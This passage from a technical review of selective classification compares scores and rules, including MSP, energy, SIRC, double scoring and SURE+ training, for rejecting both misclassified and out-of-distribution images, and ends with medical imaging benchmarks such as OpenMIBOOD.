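where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs. The first term is the ideal score for detecting errors, and the density ratio in the second is the ideal score for detecting OOD inputs. When $\pi$ is zero, only the first term remains, which gives the classical rule that Chow published in 1970.

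Confidence alone can fail badly at the joint task. Narasimhan and colleagues consider a classifier trained on every class but one. Suppose the missing class is "wolf". One image has true probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.10 for wolf, and another has 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs rescales the cat and dog probabilities to add up to one. Its MSP is therefore 0.5 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, so it is more confident about the image that is probably a wolf. This example proves that no MSP threshold works for every problem, but it doesn't show how often such images occur.

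The optimal rule is hard to use because a developer rarely knows $\pi$ or what the OOD inputs will look like. For example, an input that is equally typical of both sources has a density ratio of 1. If 1% of inputs are OOD, then $q$ is 0.01 for this input and the OOD part of its expected cost is 0.05. If 10% are OOD, that part rises to 0.50, and the system should reject the input however confident the classifier is.

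Franc and colleagues offer an alternative for developers who can't assign a numerical loss to each mistake. The developer sets a minimum share of ID inputs to accept and a maximum share of OOD inputs to accept, then minimises the error rate among accepted ID inputs. The best score is still the chance of an error plus a multiple $\mu$ of the density ratio, but the two limits now determine $\mu$, and $\pi$ is no longer needed.

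In a synthetic example, the system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% among accepted ID inputs, and the best combination gave 13.3%. The chance of an error, used alone, couldn't meet both limits. The density ratio had a higher AUROC for OOD detection than the chance of an error (0.88 versus 0.76), but a lower OSCR (0.82 versus 0.86), a measure that gives credit only for ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

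### OOD scores on the joint task

Xia and Bouganis tested existing scores on networks trained to recognise 200 ImageNet classes. The table below gives results, averaged over five training runs, for a ResNet-50 that mislabelled 19% of its ID test images. Each threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions, whereas the usual FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of all ID inputs. The table shows the share of each of the other groups that is wrongly accepted.

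The close OOD column averages results on four datasets, including related ImageNet classes and iNaturalist. The far OOD column averages results on textures, two kinds of medical image and random noise. ViM combines the energy score with the size of the feature residual, which CANARY also uses.

| Score | ID errors accepted | Close OOD accepted | Far OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 45% | 38% |
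| Negative entropy | 54% | 41% | 31% |
| Energy | 70% | 46% | 18% |
| GradNorm | 88% | 60% | 22% |
| ViM | 78% | 59% | 15% |

All three OOD methods accepted far more errors than MSP did. Xia and Bouganis expected this, because training fits the softmax probabilities to the chance of each label, and these methods use information outside those probabilities. They conclude that the methods improve OOD detection mainly by moving errors closer to correct predictions. That fits the results on close OOD images, which energy separated from correct predictions no better than MSP did. But energy accepted less than half as many far OOD images as MSP, which doesn't fit their conclusion.

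The best score therefore depends on the mix of inputs. Energy accepts 18 percentage points more of the errors than MSP, or about 3.4 extra mistakes per 100 ID inputs, but it accepts about 20 fewer of every 100 far OOD inputs. If accepting an error and accepting an OOD input are equally bad, energy is better once far OOD inputs make up more than about 14% of the total. If accepting an OOD input is five times as bad, energy is better from about 3%. When the OOD inputs are close, energy is worse than MSP whatever their share.

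Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern when they varied the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalties for the two mistakes. MSP did best when ID errors made up most of the total penalty. As OOD inputs became more common or were penalized more heavily, energy and ViM overtook it on the far datasets but never on the close ones. A developer can choose the penalties but usually has little idea what share of inputs will be OOD, and even less idea whether they will be close or far.

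### SIRC

To reduce this dependence, Xia and Bouganis proposed a way to combine two scores called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). The primary score $S_1$ is MSP or negative entropy, which is good at detecting errors. The secondary score $S_2$ comes from the features and should be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The combined score is

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right),$$

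where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for MSP. The first bracket measures how uncertain the classifier is, and the second increases that uncertainty when the features look unusual.

Only ID data is needed to set the constants. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the ID mean of $S_2$, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. The second bracket is then 1.05 for an input with an average $S_2$, 2 at three standard deviations below the mean, and 8.4 at five.

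The factor is close to 1 for most of the familiar inputs, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as $S_1$ does and keeps the softmax information about errors. An OOD input with very unusual features moves down the ranking. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.95 and average features scores −0.053. An image with an MSP of 0.99 and features five standard deviations below the mean scores −0.084, so it ranks lower despite its higher confidence.

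SIRC also helps on the ten inputs to the cat-and-dog network, with MSP as the primary score and energy as the secondary one. SIRC multiplies the aeroplane's uncertainty by 2.3 because its energy is low, so the aeroplane now ranks below the cat photographed from behind. AUROC on the joint task rises from 88% with MSP alone to 92% with SIRC.

On the ResNet-50, SIRC with negative entropy and the residual accepted 54% of errors, 40% of close OOD images and 15% of far ones. It matched ViM on far images while accepting fewer errors. On close images, it performed almost the same as entropy alone, so most of its advantage over MSP there came from using entropy as the primary score.

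SIRC can also tolerate a bad secondary score. On images from colonoscopies, the residual separated OOD images from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 38%, worse than chance. ViM accepted 45% of these images, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18%, almost the same share as entropy alone. The residuals of these images tended to be smaller than those of familiar images, so SIRC's factor stayed near 1.

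Xia and Bouganis later extended SIRC to several secondary scores, each with its own factor. With three secondary scores (the residual, the size of the feature vector and the distance to the nearest training images), a ResNet-50 accepted about 25% of OOD images on average, compared with 28% with the best single one. But it also accepted about one percentage point more of the errors.

The formula's main weakness is that it multiplies uncertainty by a term based on the features. If MSP is 1, the first bracket is zero, and the input gets the highest possible score no matter how unusual its features are. An image with an MSP of 0.9999 and features five standard deviations below the mean still scores −0.0008, far above an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.95. CANARY instead adds the logarithms of two percentiles, so a very unusual residual can outweigh high confidence.

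### Estimating the optimal rule

Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule doesn't have SIRC's form, so SIRC can't be optimal in general. Their method adds the two parts of the optimal rule, using MSP for the chance that the label is right and an existing OOD score in place of the density ratio.

Xia and Bouganis had argued against adding scores, because a weighted sum of MSP and a feature score loses much of MSP's ability to detect errors. Their argument is compatible with the theory, because the density ratio added there is close to zero for most familiar inputs, while a raw feature score varies among them and so changes their order. If the feature score is first transformed so that it is nearly constant over its normal range, a sum can preserve the order of familiar inputs as well as SIRC does.

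When both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, the optimal rule uses a product. The system should reject when $1 - (1-q)\,m$ exceeds the loss from rejecting, so the best score is the probability that the input is familiar multiplied by the probability that the label is right. The problem with SIRC is that it multiplies the uncertainty, which lets complete confidence cancel any evidence of novelty. The optimal rule avoids this by multiplying the confidence.

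Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on an ImageNet classifier. Half the test inputs were OOD, and accepting one carried three times the penalty of accepting a misclassified in-distribution input. The table gives the area under the curve of average penalty against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better. SIRC and the additive method both used the residual.

| OOD dataset | MSP | SIRC | Additive method |
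|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.208 |

The additive method beat SIRC on five of the eight datasets, but it trailed by enough on the other three that their averages were almost equal. On textures and ImageNet-O, it did worse than MSP alone. When the OOD score was the size of the feature vector, the additive method did worse than MSP on all eight datasets, while SIRC was never worse than MSP by more than 0.007.

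On CIFAR-100, however, the additive method with feature size clearly beat SIRC on all five OOD datasets in one test, averaging 0.25 to SIRC's 0.33. The optimal rule works well only if its estimates are accurate, and a bad OOD score hurts the additive method more than it hurts SIRC. Developers who have no OOD examples to check the score against therefore have a good reason to prefer SIRC.

A team that can collect unlabelled inputs during deployment can estimate the density ratio directly. Such a sample mixes ID and OOD inputs. If a share $s$ of it is ID, then

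$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = \frac{1}{1-s}\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{mixed})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} - s\right)$$

A network trained to distinguish the training data from the mixed sample provides the ratio on the right. To estimate $s$, Narasimhan and colleagues use a few inputs known to be familiar. The OOD density is zero for these inputs, so the ratio on the right should equal $s$. If $s$ is 0.9 and an image is three times as common in the mixed sample as in the training data, its OOD density is (3 − 0.9)/0.1, or 21, times its training density.

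In tests on CIFAR-100, this method had the lowest cost on five of seven OOD datasets when the OOD images in the mixed sample came from the same dataset as the test OOD images, even though only 10% of the sample was OOD. When they came from a different dataset, the additive method, which needs no OOD data, often did better, even though 90% of the sample was OOD. Inputs collected during deployment are therefore most useful if future OOD inputs resemble past ones.

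### Judging a detector by the errors it stops

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that if the goal is to stop wrong predictions, researchers should measure that directly and leave out whether an input is OOD. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope.

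They tested two network designs on 27 OOD datasets, giving 54 scenarios. A third of the datasets contained new classes, a third contained familiar images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and a third contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make the network fail. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. Even with new classes, where every OOD prediction is wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most scenarios. The errors it missed were on ID images, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

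That percentage depends on how common OOD inputs are. If half the inputs come from new classes and the classifier mislabels 7.5% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector misses 7% of the errors. If only 1% of the inputs come from new classes, it misses 88%, because most errors are on familiar inputs. A balanced test can therefore make a perfect OOD detector look much more protective than it would be in a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes.

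The simulated detector had the opposite problem on altered images, rejecting many correct predictions. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was 94% accurate on the original images. When Guérin and colleagues raised the brightness factor to two, three and four, its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38%. Each prediction is still either right or wrong, but there is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD.

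They then compared six real monitors in pairs and found that the rankings for detecting OOD inputs differed from those for stopping errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. Researchers who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that stops the most errors.

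Guérin and colleagues also suggest leaving out misclassified training images when fitting a monitor, as CANARY does with its stored features. With Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified. They did not test the change on any other monitor.

The argument for a combined score is convincing where the only decision is whether to use a prediction, but a team that also watches for new kinds of input still needs out-of-distribution detection.

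### Familiar classes that look different

After a covariate shift, such as a hospital's change of scanner, a classifier may still label many images correctly. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) therefore propose that the system should accept a shifted image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. The system should always reject images from new classes. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* similarly proposes rejecting several types of error together.

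Averly and Chao show why a fixed policy fails on the paintings, toys and other depictions in ImageNet-R. They set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. The table gives the results for three networks, two of which are versions of CLIP.

| Network | Correct labels on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 72% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 61% | 92% |
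| CLIP, largest transformer | 88% | 96% |

The largest network labels 88% of the shifted images correctly, so rejecting them all would waste those predictions. Yet a test that counts every shifted image as OOD would rank this network worst, with an FPR95 of 96%. The ResNet-50 mislabels almost two thirds of the images, so accepting them all would be a poor policy. Even with the MSP threshold, at least about half of its labels for accepted images are wrong.

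In the cost-based rule, $q$ should therefore be the probability that an input belongs to a new class, not that it looks unusual. A feature score that falls after a change of camera would raise the estimate of $q$ and make the system reject predictions that are still correct. Xia and Bouganis define OOD inputs as belonging to new classes, so their results don't show how often SIRC would make this mistake.

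Averly and Chao compared MSP, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm and ViM on several ImageNet networks. MSP was the best at rejecting errors on ordinary images with every network, and generally the best at separating correct from wrong predictions on shifted images. No score was consistently the best on new classes. There, MSP fell behind on the more accurate networks but was the best with the CLIP ResNet-50.

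They also report that wrong predictions on shifted images are easier to detect when the network is more accurate on those images. This is hard to judge from the F1 score they used, because F1 rises with accuracy even when the detector rejects nothing. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted predictions that are correct and the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. A system that accepted every ImageNet-R image would have an F1 of 0.53 with the ResNet-50 and 0.93 with the largest CLIP network.

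Their results on thresholds are easier to interpret. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images, they accepted fewer images from new classes with every score. MSP improved the most and reached about the same level as the newer methods. This is direct evidence that the usual FPR95 penalises MSP for giving low scores to misclassified ID images.

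## Rejecting with two scores and two thresholds

SIRC and similar methods merge confidence and familiarity into one number before the system decides. A system can instead keep the two scores separate and require an input to pass a test on each. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* calls this double scoring. The system accepts an input only if

$$s_{\text{ID}} \ge \tau_{\text{ID}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{OOD}} \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}},$$

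where $s_{\text{ID}}$ is a score that detects errors well, usually MSP, and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the thresholds for the cat-and-dog network are 0.88 for MSP and 6 for energy. Of the ten inputs, the system then accepts all six correct predictions and one error, the small dog. MSP rejects the blurry cat, energy rejects the aeroplane, and both reject the page of text. Neither score does as well alone, because to keep all six correct predictions, MSP must also accept the aeroplane, and energy must also accept the blurry cat.

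With two separate thresholds, high confidence can't cancel evidence of novelty, whereas in SIRC it can. But the two tests don't account for how narrowly an input passes. The cost-based rule adds the risk of an error to the risk of novelty, so it may reject an input that barely passes both tests.

Franc and colleagues had already combined existing scores in a weighted sum in 2023. In one test on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the system had to accept at least 80% of ID images and at most 21% of OOD images. The error rate among accepted ID images was 0.68% with MSP, 0.67% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.65% with both. The combination matched the better single score on AUROC (the nearest-neighbour distance) and on OSCR (MSP), but improved little on either score's best results.

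### DS-F1 and DS-AURC

The study defines two measures for double scoring. Let $T$ be the number of correct predictions that the system accepts, $A$ the number of inputs it accepts in total, and $N$ the number of ID inputs. Precision is $T/A$ and recall is $T/N$, so their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A+N}$$

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In the toy set it is 12/15, or 80%, compared with 75% for the best threshold on either score alone. Because $N$ includes misclassified inputs, even a perfect detector can't reach 100%. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, the maximum is $2a/(1+a)$, or 87% at 77% accuracy.

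DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve to two scores. Coverage here means the share of ID inputs accepted, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. DS-AURC averages the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds gives at each level of coverage. To accept five of the eight ID inputs in the toy set, MSP alone must also accept the aeroplane, for a risk of 1/6. Energy alone includes the blurry cat among the five, for a risk of 1/5, while using both scores gives a risk of zero.

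The study proves that DS-F1 is never lower than ordinary F1 and DS-AURC is never higher than ordinary AURC. This follows from the definitions. If one threshold is so low that every input passes it, only the other score matters, so every single-score rule is also a two-score rule. The best two-score rule therefore can't be worse than the best single-score rule, even if the second score is a random number.

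It also applies only to the data used to choose the thresholds. Both measures pick the best pair using the labels of the evaluated images, so chance patterns in those images can improve the result. This is less of a problem for ordinary AURC, because a single score usually has only one threshold for each level of coverage.

One of the study's results contradicts the guarantee. The acceptance rule treats the two scores alike, so swapping their roles should not change the result. On CIFAR-100 with near OOD images, DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 198 with MSP as the ID score and ViM as the OOD score, but 673 with the roles reversed. MSP alone gave 202, so a correct search over thresholds could not have returned 673. A reversed sign or an unsuitable set of candidate thresholds might explain the error. MSP's record at detecting errors is a better reason to use it as the ID score than this comparison,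 which the study cites.

### Gains on near and far OOD images

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

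The table gives DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000. MSP is always the ID score. Gram checks whether correlations among the network's internal features stay within the range seen in training.

| Second score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP alone) | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 198 | 343 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
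| Nearest neighbour | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |
| Gram | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |

With CIFAR-100, adding Gram to MSP lowered DS-AURC by 15% on far OOD images, and adding ViM lowered it by 13%. On near OOD images, no second score in the table lowered it by more than 3%, a reduction so small that choosing the thresholds on the test data may explain part of it. With ImageNet, the largest reduction was 6% on near images and 21% on far ones.

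The largest gains came from second scores that use the network's features. Maximum logit and energy helped less on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet, probably because MSP already comes from the same logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, designed their score to recover information that is lost between the features and the logits. It ranks inputs by

$$\alpha \lVert r \rVert - S_{\text{energy}},$$

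where $r$ is the feature residual. The constant $\alpha$ makes the first term as large, on average, as the maximum logit. A high value indicates novelty. An image can therefore fail the ViM test because of its residual even if its logits look normal.

Gram is the most surprising entry because it was the worst score on CIFAR-100 when used alone, with an AURC of 549 on far OOD images. But a second score only has to reject some of the OOD images that MSP accepts, without rejecting many correct predictions, so it can help even if it doesn't rank all inputs well. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, Gram rejected about 30% of far OOD images but 8% of near ones. If MSP would have accepted many of those far images, adding a loose Gram threshold would reject them while losing few correct predictions. Gram's low rejection rate on near OOD images would also explain why it added almost nothing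 there.

The best score to pair with MSP depended on the network and dataset. Gram helped most on far images for CIFAR-100 but barely helped on ImageNet, while the Mahalanobis distance went from one of the weakest to the best. A team would have to test candidate scores on its own network, which again requires some OOD images.

On ImageNet, the difference between near and far also comes partly from how the benchmark was built. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which images are semantically close to 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Sets count as far because detectors work well on them, so detectors will help more on those sets. The CIFAR-100 groups are better evidence because they are based on image content.

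A second score sometimes helps on near OOD images too. The researchers also fine-tuned DINOv3, a larger pretrained transformer, on ImageNet. Adding ReAct, a variant of the energy score, lowered DS-AURC from 168 to 146 on near OOD images and from 48 to 39 on far ones. Better features may make a second score useful even for images that resemble the training data.

The numbers in different columns aren't comparable, because each depends on the number of OOD images as well as their difficulty. One near set for ImageNet has 49,000 images, more than the benchmark's 45,000 ID test images, while the textures set has about 5,000. Franc and colleagues warn that such benchmarks contain an unrealistically high share of OOD inputs. A second score would help less in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

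### Why MSP beat the maximum logit on DeiT

When each score works alone on the mixed ImageNet test, MSP is well ahead of both logit scores.

| Score | Near OOD and errors, AURC | Far OOD and errors, AURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241 | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 303 | 157 |
| Energy | 356 | 214 |

This seems to conflict with the maximum logit's advantage in OOD detection on large classifiers. Part of the explanation is that the mixed test also requires the score to reject misclassified ID images, which were 18% of the total for DeiT. The CIFAR-100 network shows the effect with near OOD images. The maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP for pure OOD detection (81.2% compared with 80.8%), but a slightly worse AURC on the mixed test (204 compared with 203).

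The gap on DeiT is too large for that to explain all of it, and MSP also does better there when errors don't count. Wang and colleagues measured DeiT's AUROC for OOD detection at 79.5% with MSP and 72.8% with energy. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports the same order for another transformer, Swin-T, with averages of 82.5% for MSP, 81.2% for the maximum logit and 78.2% for energy. But on a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured 89.6% for the maximum logit and 85.2% for MSP on far OOD images. Whether the maximum logit beats MSP therefore depends on the network.

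Training methods probably cause much of this variation. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared two published versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture. The newer version was about four points more accurate on ImageNet, but its AUROC for OOD detection was about 12 points lower. To find the cause, they trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one technique at a time. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the decline in OOD detection with the maximum logit. Erasing random patches, altering colours and training for longer had little effect.

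Both harmful techniques change the labels, and both lowered the maximum logit by a larger proportion on ID images than on OOD ones. Suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 12 and an OOD image has one of 9. If training lowers the first by 40% and the second by 15%, they become 7.2 and 7.65, so the OOD image now has the higher maximum logit.

Label smoothing could produce this pattern because it limits how far the correct logit should rise above the rest. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss is smallest when the gap is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or 9.1, whereas ordinary training always rewards a larger gap. Familiar images are more likely to reach the limit, so smoothing would lower their logit scores more than those of unfamiliar images. The standard DeiT recipe includes both label smoothing and mixup, which fits DeiT's poor results with the logit scores.

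The nearest-neighbour score changed by at most one point of AUROC in the same experiments, so most of the damage was in the last layer. Xiong and colleagues partly repaired it by retraining only that layer without the two techniques. A team with such a network could do the same, or use a feature-based second score, which the ImageNet results for double scoring also suggest.

### Choosing thresholds before the OOD inputs arrive

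A more realistic test sets the thresholds on one kind of OOD image and applies them to another. The researchers chose the MSP and ReAct thresholds that gave the highest F1 on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10. They then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. The last column shows what the best thresholds for the MNIST test would have achieved.

| Rule | F1 on CIFAR-10 mix | F1 on MNIST mix, same thresholds | F1 on MNIST mix, best thresholds |
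|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 31.5% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 31.7% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 33.2% | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The pair kept its lead on the new images, where the guarantee no longer applied. This is useful evidence for double scoring, although it comes from one pair of scores and one change of dataset. But the lead over ReAct alone was only 1.1 points, and using thresholds from the wrong OOD set made the pair 5.9 points worse. ReAct alone with suitable thresholds would have beaten the pair with transferred ones by more than four points. Choosing thresholds without the future OOD data was therefore a bigger problem here than finding a second score.

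The best thresholds on the CIFAR-10 mix were 0.927 for MSP and 0.345 for ReAct. On the MNIST mix, they were 0.371 and 0.261. Both thresholds transferred from CIFAR-10 were too strict for the MNIST mix, so the system rejected correct predictions. The best rule for the MNIST mix relied mainly on ReAct and needed only a loose MSP threshold.

Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* that the best setting for a classifier with a reject option also depends on how often OOD inputs occur. Thresholds can therefore become unsuitable when OOD inputs become more frequent, even if the kinds of input stay the same.

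F1 is also a questionable target for a safety feature. Accepting one more input raises the expected F1 whenever the prediction's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 32%, that chance only has to exceed 16%, so accepting some predictions that are wrong about five times in six raises the expected F1. A team that can estimate the harm from a wrong prediction should use that estimate to choose thresholds instead.

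A team with no OOD samples can still set both thresholds from ID data. It could set the novelty threshold to accept 98% of familiar inputs, then raise the confidence threshold until the error rate among accepted familiar inputs is low enough. If the confidence test rejects 10% of familiar inputs, the two tests together reject between 10% and 12%. This controls the rejection rate for familiar inputs but leaves the share of OOD inputs accepted unknown.

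### Ordinary training, CutMix and SURE+

The study also used its measures to compare training methods. In one example, CutMix, which pastes images together and mixes their labels, improved OOD detection over ordinary training but lowered the best DS-F1 from 56.5% to 53.9%. A team that looked only at OOD detection would have chosen the network that did worse on the joint task.

The averages over all the CIFAR-100 tests are less favourable to CutMix. All figures below use MSP alone, and the AURC values are multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns give DS-AURC for errors and OOD images together.

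| Training | Accuracy | Errors, AURC | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC | Joint, near | Joint, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 61.6 | 80.8% | 79.3% | 202 | 368 |
| CutMix | 77.8% | 68.7 | 77.7% | 76.5% | 258 | 427 |
| SURE | 80.6% | 44.6 | 79.2% | 74.2% | 199 | 393 |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 39.4 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 173 | 314 |

CutMix was worse than ordinary training at both tasks, despite slightly higher accuracy. But CutMix may have damaged the features less than the logits, as Xiong and colleagues found for mixup. Adding the nearest-neighbour score lowered CutMix's joint result on far images from 427 to 312, better than the 335 for ordinary training with the same pair of scores, though CutMix remained worse on near images.

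SURE+, the study's own training method, revises a recipe that Yuting Li and colleagues introduced in *SURE* (2024). The original recipe improved error detection considerably on CIFAR-100 but worsened OOD detection, especially on images very different from the training data.

SURE+ keeps RegMixup and uses newer versions of the search for flat minima and the averaging of weights. The average now favours weights from recent training steps, and a final pass over the training images recalculates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its features. The main addition is RegPixMix, which mixes images with textures but keeps their original labels.

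It drops two parts of SURE. The first is a last layer that uses only the angle between the features and each class's weights. The second is correctness ranking loss, which trains the network to be more confident on images it has classified correctly more often during training. Removing the angle-based layer lowered the joint result with MSP from 199 to 188 on near images and from 393 to 368 on far ones. Removing the ranking loss lowered it further on far images, to 352.

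*RCL* (Zhu, 2024) gives one reason why such a loss might not suit joint training. Simply adding correctness ranking loss to LogitNorm, an OOD detection method, did not work because the two objectives conflicted during training. Teaching the model to detect errors first and OOD inputs afterwards reduced the conflict.

The SURE+ paper reports that every component contributes, but the evidence is uneven. Changing the weight-averaging method raised the joint result on far images, where lower is better, from 352 to 420, and recalculating the normalisation statistics brought it back to 356. The newer search for flat minima then raised it slightly, to 368. Only RegPixMix brought it well below 352, to 314.

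On near OOD images, better training helped more than a second score. SURE+ reached 173 with MSP alone, while no pair of scores got below 196 with ordinary training. On far images, SURE+ with MSP alone did about as well as ordinary training with MSP and Gram. Combining the two approaches also helped, and SURE+ with the nearest-neighbour score reached 253. Some of the gain comes from SURE+'s higher accuracy, which also lowers AURC.

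SURE+ had a smaller advantage on DINOv3. Its best joint result on near images was 145, while PixMix, a simpler method that also mixes images with textures, reached 140 with the Mahalanobis distance as its second score.

### Sending rejected inputs to a reviewer or a novelty queue

Two thresholds also tell the system why it rejected an input, so it can choose what to do next.

| | Passes the novelty test | Fails the novelty test |
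|---|---|---|
| Passes the confidence test | Accept the label | Send to the novelty queue |
| Fails the confidence test | Ask a reviewer to choose a label | Send to the novelty queue |

In the toy example, the blurry cat goes to a reviewer, who decides between "cat" and "dog". The aeroplane goes to the novelty queue, where engineers can look for new kinds of object or a fault in the camera. Asking the reviewer whether the aeroplane is a cat or a dog would waste time and might add a wrong label to the training data. A system that uses SIRC could record the two underlying scores to help route inputs this way, but you can't tell from its single threshold which score caused the rejection.

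The reason given for a rejection is only as reliable as the scores. A hairless cat might go to the novelty queue even though the classifier labeled it correctly. A wolf that resembles a husky might pass the novelty test and fail the confidence test, so reviewers also need a "none of these" option. That option matters most for near-OOD inputs, which novelty scores often miss.

The novelty test can also help a team notice when its thresholds need changing. Suppose it normally rejects 5% of familiar inputs, and one week it rejects 14.5% of all inputs. If it caught every OOD input, OOD inputs made up 10% of the total, because $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.145$. If it missed some, the true share is higher. This estimate needs no OOD examples, but it assumes that familiar inputs still look the same. A new camera could raise the rejection rate without introducing any new classes, so engineers should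 look at a sample from the queue before changing the thresholds.

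## Medical image classifiers: rejection with few classes and changing equipment

Medical classifiers often have only two or three classes, and hospitals regularly replace the scanners and cameras that produce their images. Work on CIFAR and ImageNet suggests using MSP to detect errors and a feature-based score to detect unfamiliar inputs. Medical studies broadly support that division, but they also show that a feature-based score may mostly detect new equipment when the clinic needs it to detect new diseases.

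### OpenMIBOOD: 24 scores on cells, instruments and brain scans

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks and compares 24 scores that need no retraining. Each benchmark has its own classifier and three groups of unusual images.

| Benchmark | Classes | Covariate shift | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Dividing cell, lookalike, neither | Other scanners | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cells with other stains |
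| Gallbladder surgery | Six instruments, no instrument | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI | Normal, Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart, abdomen |

The CT scans show the same patients as the MRI scans, so the two labels still apply. The label "dividing cell" also still applies to dividing cells from another cancer. Some of the near OOD images are therefore covariate shifts by the definition used here. Gutbrod and colleagues counted the CT scans as near OOD because they expected the classifier to be unreliable on them.

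The table gives AUROCs for separating near-OOD images from ID images. The all-layers version of the Mahalanobis distance is a weighted sum of the distances from every stage of the network, with weights fitted to examples of ID and OOD images.

| Score | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Maximum logit | 56.6% | 40.2% | 49.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
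| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |

MSP was close to chance on all three benchmarks. Feature-based scores averaged 66%, 71% and 92%, compared with 56%, 49% and 52% for scores based on probabilities or logits. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the scores' settings on samples from the near OOD datasets, which a clinic wouldn't normally have.

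MSP fails on images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The surgery classifier labelled many of these instruments "grasper" with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for its "grasper" predictions on familiar images. MSP had an AUROC of 35% on this dataset, while the last-layer Mahalanobis distance reached 95%. Using features doesn't guarantee success, since the nearest-neighbour score also uses them and reached only 41%.

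Some of MSP's other low results are weak evidence about its quality. On the bowel images its AUROC was 28%, because the classifier predicted "no instrument" with high confidence. Only ten of the 1,000 images contain an instrument, so that prediction was usually right. On frames with moderate smoke, MSP's AUROC was 24%. Four of the five videos that supplied these frames were also training videos, whereas the clean test frames, which counted as familiar, came from an operation that the classifier had never seen. The smoky frames may therefore have resembled the training data more than the clean frames did.

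### New scanners are easier to detect than new diseases

The tumour benchmark makes it possible to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the disease. Two of the seven near OOD sets came from the same scanner, institute and staining method as the training images, so the main difference was the cancer. The other five also differed in equipment or staining. The following results are the averages of the published AUROCs within each group.

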